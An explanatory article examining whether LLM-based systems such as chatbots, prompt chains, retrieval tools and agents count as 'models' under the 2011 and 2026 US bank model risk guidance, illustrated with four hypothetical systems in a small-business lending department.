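# Whether LLM Pipelines and Agents Count as "Models" Under Financial Model Risk Rules

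## Model risk rules and LLM systems: the basics

Model risk management is the process by which a bank lists, tests, approves, monitors and retires its models. These models usually turn data into a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default, the price of a rarely traded bond, or the capital a bank should hold to cover losses in a bad year. Bank supervisors publish guidance on managing models, which covers only systems that meet its definition of a model.

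After ChatGPT's success in 2023, banks began building systems on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that produce text. Some summarise documents or answer questions from staff, while others can take actions, such as changing a customer's record. If a system counts as a model under model risk rules, it gets a named owner, independent testing and regular review. Otherwise it may get far less scrutiny, even where its mistakes would do more harm.

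Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. For fifteen years, their main text on model risk was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the 2011 guidance). On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the text attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the 2026 guidance). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI.

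### Acting on a number that may be wrong

Suppose a bank lends $10 million to small firms. Its model estimates that 2% of the money will go to firms that default within a year, and the bank expects to lose 40% of what those firms owe. The expected loss is therefore $80,000, and the bank sets its interest rates to cover losses of up to $100,000. If the true default rate is 4%, the bank loses $160,000, which the rates don't cover, even though every loan officer followed the procedure.

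Suppose the 2% was accurate for shops and restaurants, whose records the developers had used, but a manager applied the model to building contractors. The bank loses money even though the statistics are sound.

In 2011, the agencies defined model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank relies on model results that are wrong or that it misuses. They attributed this risk to errors in a model or wrong use of a sound one. Misuse can occur without carelessness, as when a bank deliberately extends a model to a new product, or when its customers change their behaviour while the model stays the same. The agencies said the risk grows with the model's complexity, with uncertainty about its inputs and assumptions, and with how widely the bank uses it and how much depends on it.

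The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to consider models in the aggregate, because several may share data or an assumption and fail together. A bank that builds ten tools on one LLM has this kind of dependence, whether or not it classifies the tools as models.

The 2026 definition covers a narrower range of harm. It refers to adverse *financial* consequences, while the 2011 definition also included damage to a bank's reputation. A note that the Federal Reserve added to its old cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives part of the background. In June 2025, the Board announced that reputational risk would no longer be part of its bank examinations.

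### What follows once a bank lists a model

A bank's model inventory is its register of models. Under the 2011 guidance, business units should promptly identify new or changed models that they own, and one party should keep a firm-wide list. Each entry covers the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned tests. It also lists the model's components, which may themselves be models. In most banks, this entry triggers the rest of the model risk process, so a tool that nobody enters isn't scheduled for testing. The 2026 guidance is less prescriptive, describing the inventory as common industry practice and leaving its contents largely to the bank.

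Under the 2026 text, the bank then decides how much attention the model deserves based on its materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a matter of judgment, but a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk generally ranks above one that does neither. If a model is immaterial, the bank can limit its work to identifying it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material.

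Banks commonly turn such judgments into a rating, or risk tier, that sets the minimum work required. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who work at Wells Fargo but write in their own name, propose a rating based on how much the business relies on the output, how serious errors would be, how complex the modelling is and whether the necessary controls are feasible. They tie a model's inherent risk directly to its use, so the same technology can fall into different tiers.

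Then comes validation, critical testing of whether a model works as intended and where it fails. The agencies set out three elements in 2011. Take a model that estimates the chance of default within a year:

- For conceptual soundness, a validator examines the design: why the developers chose these variables, and whether the borrowers in their data resemble the bank's own.
- For outcomes analysis, the validator compares estimates with events. Back-testing is the strictest version, in which the validator checks forecasts against actual defaults from a period that the developers did not use, over the same one-year horizon.
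- Ongoing monitoring continues after launch. Staff verify that data inputs remain accurate and that nobody alters the code without approval, and they compare the results with those of other models.

Monitoring under the 2011 text also covered overrides, cases where staff reject the model's output. If loan officers often overrule a credit model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

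Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review every model at least annually and to keep any model with significant deficiencies out of use or under very tight constraints. The 2026 text sets no fixed interval for reviews. Under that text, validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model sooner if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as limits on use.

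Effective challenge underlies all of this. It is the agencies' term for critical analysis by people who are objective, understand the model and can get it changed. In 2011 the agencies said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, and one who reports to nobody senior may find a flaw but be unable to stop the launch. In 2026 the agencies put less weight on organisational structure, writing that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on how a bank arranges its risk function, although challengers still need enough independence to stay objective.

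Much of this framework depends on having an output that later events can confirm or refute, such as a default forecast. A paragraph summarising a borrower's accounts mostly can't be checked this way, so a validator has to judge it by some other standard.

### Guidance and binding rules

None of the above is law. Under the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), which is itself a regulation, regulations create legal obligations, while guidance conveys a supervisor's expectations and general views on good practice. The Board does not take enforcement action based on guidance, and its examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with it, including through a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal notice that directs a bank to fix a problem. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice.

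Two public interest groups opposed the 2021 rule during the agencies' consultation. One argued that supervisors need to be able to criticise imprudent practices before they become violations, especially at large banks, where delay could contribute to a wider crisis. The Board adopted the rule without substantive changes, and the agencies repeated in 2026 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

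That phrase does have legal force, and its meaning became stricter in August 2026, when the OCC and the FDIC defined an unsafe or unsound practice by regulation (OCC, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention*, 2026). The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely, if it continues, to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The bar for an MRA is somewhat lower, since examiners need only show that such harm "could reasonably be expected" or that the bank has broken a banking law. Anything less serious can prompt at most an informal observation, unless it breaks some other law, and the bank's management decides how to respond.

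The new definition of “unsafe or unsound practices” took effect on November 2, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). A practice that meets it can lead to a cease-and-desist order, a fine or the loss of deposit insurance. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

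During the consultation, some commenters argued that a bank's policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. This matters for models because a missing entry in a model inventory is a paperwork lapse, which on its own would seldom meet the new standard for an MRA, whereas a flawed credit model that misprices a large loan book might.

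The "model" label matters mainly because banks write it into their own policies. The 2011 guidance advised them to do so, and to have internal audit check that staff comply and that the model inventory is complete. A loan officer or developer who skips validation breaks the bank's rule, even if no supervisor could punish the bank for it.

### How LLM systems work

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

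p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text that a user or program supplies at the start.

Suppose the text so far is "The firm's debt has", and the network gives "risen" a probability of 0.55 and "fallen" 0.30. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "risen", but software that samples from these probabilities will write "fallen" in about three runs out of ten. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely to be chosen. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list this randomness as an obstacle to validation because it can prevent testers from reproducing an output exactly.

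The probabilities depend on the training text and the prompt. The procedure does not look up the firm's debt, so unless the accounts are in the prompt, the LLM can only produce a plausible sentence. Even with the accounts, it can make mistakes. The Wells Fargo group warns of outputs that capture a trend but grossly misstate the details, especially financial figures. Researchers call such false but fluent output hallucination.

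Banks rarely use an LLM on its own. One common arrangement is the prompt chain, a sequence of LLM calls in which each step's output feeds the next. The developer sets the order in advance, and an early error carries into later steps.

A retrieval system searches a document store and gives the passages it finds to an LLM, which writes the answer. In a typical design, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, selects the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and places them in the prompt. The answer can be wrong because the search returned the wrong passages or because the LLM misread the right ones.

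An agent receives a goal and a set of tools, such as a database query or a payment function, and chooses its own next steps. The LLM writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the LLM writes its next request. Two runs with the same goal may take different steps. Some tools only read information, but others change records or move money, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has read the output. In a framework for its examiners, the OCC (2026) notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

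All of these can run on an LLM that a vendor runs on its own computers. The bank's software reaches the LLM through a vendor API, sending text over a network and getting text back. The vendor can update the LLM, which can change the answers even when the bank has changed nothing.

### Two meanings of "model"

AI developers use the word "model" differently, to mean a trained network. In practice, this is a large file of numbers that encode what the network learned. GPT and Claude are models in this sense.

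Supervisors use "model" to mean a method or system that a bank uses for some purpose. In 2011 the agencies divided it into an input component, a processing component and a reporting component that turns estimates into useful business information. A hand-built formula for pricing bonds can qualify, even though it contains no trained network. One network can also be part of a dozen bank systems, each with its own purpose and risk. So calling GPT a "language model" doesn't determine whether it counts as a model under these rules.

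The two meanings of "model" do get mixed. When the agencies wrote in 2026 that "generative AI and agentic AI models" fall outside their guidance, they seem to have used the word loosely, in something like the developers' sense. It is safest to use "model" only in the supervisors' sense and to call the developers' object an LLM or a network.

### Four systems in one lending department

A hypothetical bank's small-business lending department runs four systems. The first and third resemble uses that Bhattacharyya and colleagues report or describe, such as summarising customer calls and searching internal policy documents.

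The assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that the bank licenses from a vendor and accesses through the vendor's API. A loan officer uploads a borrower's accounts, and the assistant returns a one-page written summary of sales, debts and anything unusual. The bank licensed it for these summaries, but officers can type any other request into the same chat window.

The rating chain is a prompt chain with three LLM calls. The first extracts figures from a borrower's financial statements, the second computes ratios from them, and the third outputs a grade from 1 (safest) to 10. Say a firm owes $2.4 million, earns $800,000 a year and pays $200,000 in interest. Its debt is three times its earnings, its earnings cover the interest four times, and the chain returns a 4. If the first call swaps two digits and reads the debt as $4.2 million, the second call correctly computes a debt-to-earnings ratio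 of 5.25 from the wrong figure, and the third bases its grade on that ratio.

The policy search is a retrieval system over the bank's lending manual. An officer might ask whether the bank accepts a short lease as security. The system finds the relevant passages and writes an answer of a few sentences, citing section numbers so the officer can check it.

The limit agent manages credit lines, the amounts that business customers may borrow at will. It reads account data, decides which other records to check, and calls the bank's default-probability model, a conventional statistical model that the bank validated some years ago. It then raises, lowers, or keeps the customer's credit line. It can change a line by up to $25,000 without approval, but a loan officer must approve larger changes.

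## Quantitative estimates: the 2011 US definition and generated text

Of the four systems in the lending department, only the rating chain outputs a number. The assistant and the policy search return prose, and the limit agent changes a credit line. This difference mattered under the 2011 guidance because the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates". They did not define that phrase, and after ChatGPT was released, banks disagreed about whether text from an LLM could qualify.

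The agencies replaced this definition in April 2026, but banks that copied it into their own policies will keep applying it until they change those policies.

### The definition, clause by clause

Under the 2011 text, a model is a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns input data into quantitative estimates, using theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics.

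"Method, system, or approach" covers almost any way of working, including a formula on paper, a program, or a routine that staff carry out by hand. Informal tools can also fall under the definition. The agencies singled out the spreadsheets and small databases that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk when they generate estimates. The word "quantitative" does exclude a loan officer who reads a file and forms an opinion without calculating anything. An LLM meets this requirement because it produces every token by calculation.

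The theories and techniques can be statistical, economic, financial or mathematical, and any one kind is enough. A bond-pricing formula rests on financial theory, while a default model usually rests on statistical technique, as LLMs do. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025), president of the Model Risk Managers' International Association, describes generative AI as built to forecast the next token and says it learns to approximate the distribution of its training data.

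The kinship shows in the formulas. Many default models use logistic regression, which adds up a borrower's weighted characteristics into a score z and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The formula for token probabilities reduces to this one when the vocabulary has only two tokens, the temperature is 1, and z is the difference between their scores. The fitting is also similar, since developers of a default model choose the weights that make the defaults and repayments in their records as probable as possible, and developers of an LLM start by choosing the weights that make the training text as probable as possible. So it would be odd to call only one of these a statistical technique.

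The definition allows almost any input, so whether an approach counts as a model depends almost entirely on its output. The agencies wrote that the definition also covers quantitative approaches whose inputs are partly or wholly qualitative, or based on expert judgment, provided the output is "quantitative in nature". An example is a scorecard on which a loan officer rates a firm's management from 1 to 5 and a formula combines the ratings. A borrower's letter or the notes to its accounts would also qualify as inputs.

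The 2011 definition requires a model's output to be both quantitative and an estimate. Dollar amounts and percentages are quantitative. So are ranks, since the agencies mentioned models that "rank order risks" and said that banks should judge them by discriminatory power, the ability to separate riskier borrowers from safer ones. A grade therefore doesn't have to measure an amount. "Quantitative in nature" also seems looser than "a number". A system that sorts borrowers into strong, adequate, weak and poor conveys the same information as one that grades them from 1 to 4, and it would be strange if a bank could avoid the definition by using words instead of numbers.

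The word "estimate" suggests that the true value is uncertain. A program's prediction of how much of a credit line a customer will have drawn by December is an estimate, whereas its sum of the customer's three loans is just a total.

### Three components and a footnote

The three components that the agencies named (input, processing and reporting) are easy to find in a default model. The input component might deliver a firm's accounts, the processing component might compute a default probability of 0.07, and the reporting component might display "refer to a senior officer".

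A default model would still be considered a model if its user saw only words. In the proviso that output be quantitative, "output" could mean what leaves the processing component or what the user receives. Under the second reading, a bank could take any credit model out of scope by showing users a phrase instead of the score. The first reading makes more sense, and it also better supports calling an LLM a model, because an LLM's internal computations are numerical.

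A footnote, however, supports a narrower reading of the definition. The agencies wrote that "more qualitative approaches", meaning those that don't meet the definition, are outside the scope of the guidance but "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". So they knew that banks relied on methods that were not models, and they meant the definition to exclude some methods. The footnote doesn't describe the control process or mention an inventory, independent testing or an annual review, so a bank could argue that having a second officer read each credit memo was rigorous enough.

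### What US agencies said about borderline systems

In 2021 the agencies, by then including the FDIC, which had adopted the guidance in 2017, twice explained how they read its definition of a model. Neither explanation is about LLMs, but both deal with systems near the boundary of that definition.

The first came in April, when all three agencies issued the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (Federal Reserve, 2021). It covers the software that banks use to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law that requires them to monitor for and report money laundering. Some of this software applies simple rules, and some uses statistical methods to flag unusual transactions.

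The agencies noted that no statute or regulation defines a model for these purposes. Each bank decides case by case whether a system is a model, using all the relevant information, and no category of system has to be one. The agencies gave two examples of systems that likely fall outside the definition because they may lack one or more of the three components. One is a simple stand-alone tool that flags transactions on a single factor, such as a report of all wire transfers above a certain value. The other adds up cash transactions at a bank's branches so that the bank can file the reports the law requires on them. The agencies didn't say which component they had in mind, but it is probably the processing component, because neither system estimates anything.

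The agencies thought a threshold report was probably not a model but a statistical monitoring system might be one, although both can end in an alert. So for them, the form of the final output didn't settle whether a system was a model.

They also acknowledged that banks often lack information about what really happened after an alert, and said that testing of these models may therefore use other techniques. A system that was hard to back-test could still meet the definition. People who oppose validating LLMs often argue that it is too difficult. An AI head at a large global bank told Risk.net, for its 2026 article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, that "You cannot validate a foundation model" (a general-purpose network such as an LLM). Even if that is right, an LLM system could still meet the definition.

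The agencies added that the label shouldn't matter too much. A system should be managed safely whether the bank calls it a model, a tool or an application, and either the compliance department or the model risk group can do the work.

The second explanation is in the OCC's *Model Risk Management*, an August 2021 booklet for examiners. The OCC contrasted models with quantitative tools, which apply deterministic rules. Its examples of tools were spreadsheets that use algebraic formulas, such as sums, and "values for which the output is certain". Models yield quantitative estimates, forecasted outcomes or predictions. This is about as close as a US agency came to defining "estimate". The OCC said a bank could manage tools much more lightly than models.

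Calling an LLM "deterministic" doesn't settle whether it is a model. With the temperature turned down, an LLM returns nearly the same text every time, but a model that estimates the probability of default also returns the same number every time for the same borrower, and it is certainly a model. A sum is different because it is correct by construction if its inputs are right, while a prediction can be wrong even if it never changes.

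The booklet also has a passage on AI. After listing uses that range from credit underwriting and fraud detection to chatbots, the OCC wrote that "Some AI may meet the definition". It went on to say that AI outputs are not always quantitative, although AI typically rests on complex mathematics, and that a bank's controls should match the risk of the function that the AI supports, whatever the bank calls it. Elsewhere in the booklet it described what sound management of AI typically includes:

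- an inventory of AI uses, with a level of risk for each
- clear limits on how staff may use the AI
- processes to check that the results are sound, fair and unbiased

An examiner with this booklet could expect to find a bank's chatbot on a list somewhere, though not necessarily on the list of models.

Officials at all three US banking agencies were still non-committal in May 2025, when the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that they considered the model risk guidance relevant to AI, depending on the facts and circumstances. The GAO wrote that the principles apply to all types of model, "including AI models". A bank cannot tell from either statement whether a one-page summary is an estimate.

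The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, rescinded the booklet and the OCC's version of the money-laundering statement. The Federal Reserve withdrew its version of the statement in its letter issuing the same guidance. Both 2021 texts remain the best evidence of how the agencies read the 2011 definition while it was in force.

### The argument that an LLM is a model

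Risk managers were facing the question "when is a model not a model?", as WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* put it. The most ambitious answer is that every LLM meets the 2011 definition, whatever the bank does with it. The argument has four premises:

1. An LLM is a quantitative method that applies statistical techniques.
2. It processes input data, namely the prompt and any documents in it.
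3. The probability it computes for each token is a quantitative estimate.
4. The text reports those estimates in a form that is useful to the business.

If all four premises hold, the LLM has an input, a processing and a reporting component, and its output is quantitative at the point that mattered to the agencies. The premises about statistics and input data are sound, for the reasons already given. The conclusion therefore depends on the premises about the token probabilities and how the text uses them.

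There is a good case that the probabilities are estimates, because they are numbers about something uncertain and developers can check them against what happens. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the actual next three tokens of a document it has never processed. The probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.1. The cube root of 1/0.1 is about 2.15, so the network did as well as it would by choosing among roughly two equally likely tokens at each step. Developers compute this figure, called perplexity, over large amounts of text kept out of the training data, which is a fair analogue of back-testing.

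After training a network to forecast text, developers usually train it further to favour answers that people rate highly, which changes its probabilities. The probabilities then no longer forecast the words of any existing body of text, so it is harder to say what they estimate. Perhaps they estimate how a highly rated answer would continue. This weakens the premise that they are estimates, but does not quite defeat it.

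The premise about reporting is much weaker. When the default model displays "refer to a senior officer", the reader can infer that the estimated probability was above some cutoff. But a reader who sees the assistant's statement that a firm's debt "has risen" can't infer that the token "risen" had a probability of 0.55, and that number would reveal little about the firm's debt anyway. The software uses these probabilities to choose words, but the resulting sentence doesn't report them.

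### The bank uses the words

A loan officer bases a decision on the summary's sentence about the firm's debt, which can be false even when the network's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the network correctly estimates that the next word is "risen" in 55 out of 100 texts like this one, and it writes "risen", but this firm's debt fell. A validator who spent a month confirming the accuracy of the token probabilities would not have learned whether the bank's summaries are true. Some vendors' APIs don't return the probabilities, so the validator might not be able to check even those.

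The argument also proves too much, because it would make a classic spell-checker a model. When somebody types "laon", the program considers words the writer might have meant. Suppose "loan" makes up 200 of every million words and people who mean "loan" type "laon" once in 1,000 times, while "lain" makes up 5 of every million words and people who mean it type "laon" once in 5,000 times. Multiplying the two rates for each word gives 2 in 10 million for "loan" and 1 in a billion for "lain", so the program proposes "loan", at odds of 200 to 1. The spell-checker is a statistical method that processes input data and computes estimates, and the word on the screen is the result. The speech recognition in the bank's telephone system also fits this description. By the four premises both are models, and under the 2011 guidance each would need an inventory entry, an owner and a review at least once a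 year.

A defender could accept this. Speech recognition that transcribes "fifty thousand" as "fifteen thousand" in a customer's payment instruction can do real harm, and the bank could list the trivial systems and do very little about them. This position is coherent, but it makes the definition nearly useless as a filter and leaves all priority-setting to the later judgment about materiality.

The OCC's passage on AI also counts against the argument that numbers inside a system are enough to make it a model. The OCC said that AI typically rests on complex mathematics, so by that argument nearly all AI would be a model. Yet it wrote that only *some* AI may meet the definition, and it mentioned non-quantitative outputs separately from the mathematics that produces them. Although the passage comes from one agency's booklet for examiners, predates ChatGPT, and is hedged with "may", it is the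 most direct statement any of the three agencies made on the point.

This is compatible with the money-laundering statement, even though the agencies there were willing to look past the alert to the method behind it. A statistical monitoring system estimates how unusual a transaction is, which is what the bank wants to know, while an LLM estimates the next token, which the bank has no interest in knowing. On this reading, numbers inside a system make it a model when they estimate something about the matter the bank is deciding.

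Many people who wanted LLMs inside the framework relied on a different argument, about risk. Bhattacharyya and colleagues start from the 2011 guidance and propose extra tests for generative AI under each of its three elements of validation. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, has recommended that a bank formally classify both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models. Sharma told Risk.net that the goal is to bring hallucination and opacity into the model risk process so that somebody deals with them. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating such systems by default while the 2011 guidance was in force, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, although most banks classed them as productivity tools.

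This argument is a persuasive reason to test LLMs, because a false summary can cause a bad loan just as a false default probability can. But as a reading of the 2011 definition, it conflicts with the footnote, in which the agencies foresaw that some qualitative approaches would need rigorous control and chose to ask for that control outside the guidance. Banks were free to go further than the text required, and some did.

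### Does use decide?

Under the 2011 definition, a system can be a model before anyone uses it, and an important use does not by itself make it one. A default model that a bank finished building last month but hasn't used yet would already be a model, since the agencies wanted inventories to include models still under development and those recently retired. A spreadsheet that adds up a bank's loans for a report to its regulator has a very important use, but it only does addition. The agencies also introduced their list of typical uses with the words "Models meeting this definition might be used for", so a system had to meet the definition first. The common compromise that an LLM is neither a model nor a non-model until somebody uses it, and that the use decides, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

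A summary that persuades a credit committee to lend $10 million is the hard case for the compromise. The use is consequential, but the output is a page of prose. If use alone determined what counts as an estimate, anything the committee took seriously would qualify, including both the summary and a newspaper article.

How a bank uses an LLM can determine which output the bank relies on. A default model has one kind of output, but an LLM can return a poem, a list of figures or a credit grade, depending on the prompt. It makes little sense to ask whether an LLM's output is quantitative until the task is fixed. This is also a reason to classify each application but not the bare LLM, although Sharma recommends listing both. Validators check a model against its design objectives and business uses, and a general-purpose LLM with no particular task has none specific enough to check against. Sharma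 concedes that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense.

Use also affects how much control a system needs, but the OCC treated that as a separate matter from the label.

### One borrower file, four prompts

The file on the firm that the rating chain graded lists its debt, earnings and interest payments. It also shows sales of $6.1 million, down from $6.6 million the year before, and contains a letter in which the owner mentions that a customer who provides a fifth of those sales will leave in the spring. A loan officer gives this file to the same LLM four times and changes only the instruction.

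| Prompt | Typical output | Quantitative in nature? | An estimate? | Model under the 2011 text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the file | A page of prose | No | No | Probably not |
| Extract last year's revenue | 6,100,000 | Yes | Only if the file doesn't state it | Usually not, but arguable |
| Label the borrower pass or fail | "Pass" | Arguably, as a scale with two steps | Yes, if the label predicts repayment | Probably, if it predicts |
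| Grade the borrower from 1 to 10 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The summary might read, "Sales slipped to $6.1 million. Debt is three times earnings, and interest cover is comfortable." The LLM copied the numbers from the accounts or calculated them from the accounts, and "comfortable" is a judgment with no scale behind it. The worst error could be leaving out the departing customer, and no simple comparison with later events will show that the summary was wrong. This is one of the footnote's "more qualitative approaches". But if the officer adds "and say how likely the firm is to repay", and the LLM writes "very likely", the summary contains a forecast in words. If the bank also requires the answer to be one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", the forecast has a scale, and it is hard to see how it still differs from a grade.

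The revenue figure an LLM extracts from a company's accounts isn't clearly an estimate. The accounts state the figure, so the LLM has to copy it rather than predict it. But the output is still uncertain, because the LLM can take the previous year's column or report sales before discounts. Extraction therefore doesn't quite fit the OCC's description of a tool, which refers to "values for which the output is certain", or its description of a model.

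Copying a stated figure probably does not count as estimation, however unreliably the LLM does it. But if the file contains only nine months of accounts, with sales of $4.5 million, and the LLM returns $6 million for the year, the result is an estimate because it depends on the assumption that sales continue at the same pace.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues divide these tasks differently, by how hard the output is to test. They separate bounded outputs, such as classifications and extracted answers, from newly generated text, such as summaries. A bank can test extraction on 200 files whose revenue it already knows, and if 194 answers are correct, it can report an accuracy of 97%. The revenue prompt is the easiest of the four to test, yet it may not be a model under the 2011 wording. That definition does not clearly cover a system that makes errors when reporting facts that are themselves certain.

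Whether the pass or fail prompt produces a prediction depends on the question. If the officer asks whether earnings cover interest at least twice, the answer comes from dividing two figures in the accounts. Earnings are four times the interest, so the firm passes. In a spreadsheet, this would be a deterministic rule and hence a tool. An LLM is more likely to make errors, but its answer still isn't a prediction, so the same analysis applies as for extraction. If the officer asks whether the firm is a good credit risk, the label is a forecast with two possible values, and the system resembles any credit model that applies a cutoff to a score without showing the score.

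Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the token "pass" and 0.2 to "fail". On their face, these probabilities concern the borrower, and a bank could record them for every applicant and compare them with later defaults. The comparison might show that they are badly wrong. The objection that nobody cares about token probabilities holds for the summary but is much weaker for a pass/fail output.

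There is little room to dispute that the grade is a quantitative estimate. A 4 on a ten-point scale ranks a borrower by risk, a purpose the agencies named, and the proviso allows the grade to draw on the owner's letter as well as the accounts. Validators can also test it. Once some borrowers have defaulted, they can pair defaulters with borrowers who didn't default and count how often the defaulter has the worse grade. If that happens in only half the pairs, the grades are worthless, and the closer the share is to 100%, the greater their discriminatory power. Validators can also run the same file ten times. If the LLM returns 4 seven times, 5 twice and 3 once, the average is 4.1, and the spread shows how much the grade depends on chance.

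The "4" is an estimate even if the LLM has no theory of credit and returned that token only because it was probable after such a file and prompt. The definition requires statistical techniques, but they don't have to be good or suited to the subject. Validators examine whether the design makes sense when they assess conceptual soundness. If a poor design took a system out of scope, nobody would have to test the worst models.

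### The four example systems under the 2011 text

The assistant is not a model as long as officers use it only for written summaries, the purpose for which the bank licensed it. It then falls under the footnote, so the bank should control it rigorously but can choose how. However, the open chat window allows other uses. An officer who types "grade this borrower from 1 to 10", saves the prompt and uses it every week has built the equivalent of the home-made spreadsheets that the agencies warned about, and nobody has entered it in the inventory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this usage risk, since a ready-made LLM can serve many purposes besides the ones the bank approved.

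The rating chain is a model because it processes documents with a statistical method and returns a grade that ranks borrowers by risk. Its first call, which extracts figures, and its second, which computes ratios, might not qualify as models on their own. But under the 2011 guidance, validation covers all of a model's components, including the input component, so a validator would have to examine both calls.

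The policy search is not a model on the ordinary reading. The software scores how similar each passage of the lending manual is to the officer's question, but the bank doesn't base a decision on those scores. The correct answer is already in the manual. A wrong answer about short leases could still lead to a badly secured loan, so the footnote's rigorous control would apply here too.

The limit agent fits the 2011 definition least well. The default-probability model it calls still counts as a model, as it did before the agent existed. As for the rest of the agent, *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that agents break the assumptions behind the 2011 definition because they don't produce a single output from a fixed transformation. An agent run twice with the same instructions may query different records and reach a different result.

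Even so, if the agent sets a customer's credit line at $75,000 after weighing the default probability against other information it found, the amount reflects an uncertain judgment of how much the customer can safely borrow, and there is a good case for calling it a quantitative estimate. If the agent instead looked the amount up in a fixed table that assigns a credit line to each default probability, only the default-probability model would count as a model. In both cases the agent then changes the customer's account, but the 2011 description of a model ends with a report for somebody to act on and has no component for a system that acts by itself.

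## The 2026 US definition and its exclusion of generative and agentic AI

Under the 2011 guidance, the rating chain was a model because it produced a credit grade. Since April 17, 2026, the type of output no longer settles the question in the United States. The three banking agencies adopted a narrower definition, with a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance. The rating chain is now excluded because an LLM writes its grades, even though a grade from 1 to 10 fits the new definition almost as well as it fit the old one.

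### The new wording and the old

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance and turns input data into quantitative estimates.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of method | Quantitative | Complex and quantitative |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
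| Output | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates |
| Qualitative inputs | Allowed if the output is quantitative | No mention |
| Simple arithmetic | No express exclusion | Outside the definition |
| Deterministic rule-based software | No express exclusion | Outside, if no statistical, economic or financial theory lies behind it |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |

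The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell writes in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that the old wording could cover a wide range of quantitative tools. The firm thinks the agencies wanted banks to treat fewer systems as models.

The agencies did not say how complex a method has to be, but the threshold is probably low and meant to separate models from simple arithmetic. Elsewhere in the text, they refer to "different levels of model complexity" and say that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, which only makes sense if some models are fairly simple. A default model with two variables is therefore probably complex enough, even though it can be worked out on a pocket calculator, and an LLM easily meets the threshold.

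Dropping "mathematical" excludes some borderline calculations from the definition. Suppose a bank's treasurer has a two-year interest rate of 4.0% and a five-year rate of 4.6%, and draws a straight line between them to estimate a three-year rate of 4.2%. A cautious bank could have listed that spreadsheet as a model under the 2011 guidance, because it applied a mathematical technique to produce an estimate. Under the new text the calculation is simple arithmetic, so it is not a model.

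AI that is neither generative nor agentic can still fall within the definition despite the loss of "techniques", because the agencies wrote in the footnote that their principles apply to it. Otherwise, somebody could argue that most machine learning falls outside the definition, since developers often choose a neural network's design because it does well in tests, with little theory to explain why. Such a network could be said to apply a statistical technique but no statistical theory. The agencies also told validators that for some models, comparing them with other models or measuring which inputs drive the output may be more practical than evaluating the theory, so a system with little theoretical basis can still count as a model.

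The 2026 definition drops the 2011 text's express coverage of methods with qualitative inputs, along with the word "assumptions". This affects scorecards based on judgment. For example, a loan officer might rate a firm's management 3, its prospects 4 and its security 2, using weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fixed by a credit committee. The score is 3.1, and under the 2026 text this looks like simple arithmetic. If the bank had instead derived the same weights from a regression on past defaults, the calculation would rest on statistical theory, and the scorecard would be a traditional statistical model of the kind the agencies kept in scope.

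A method that relies on expert judgment can still be a model, since the agencies still discuss models whose design depends heavily on it. They also did not limit "input data" to numbers, so a borrower's letter can be an input in 2026, as it could in 2011.

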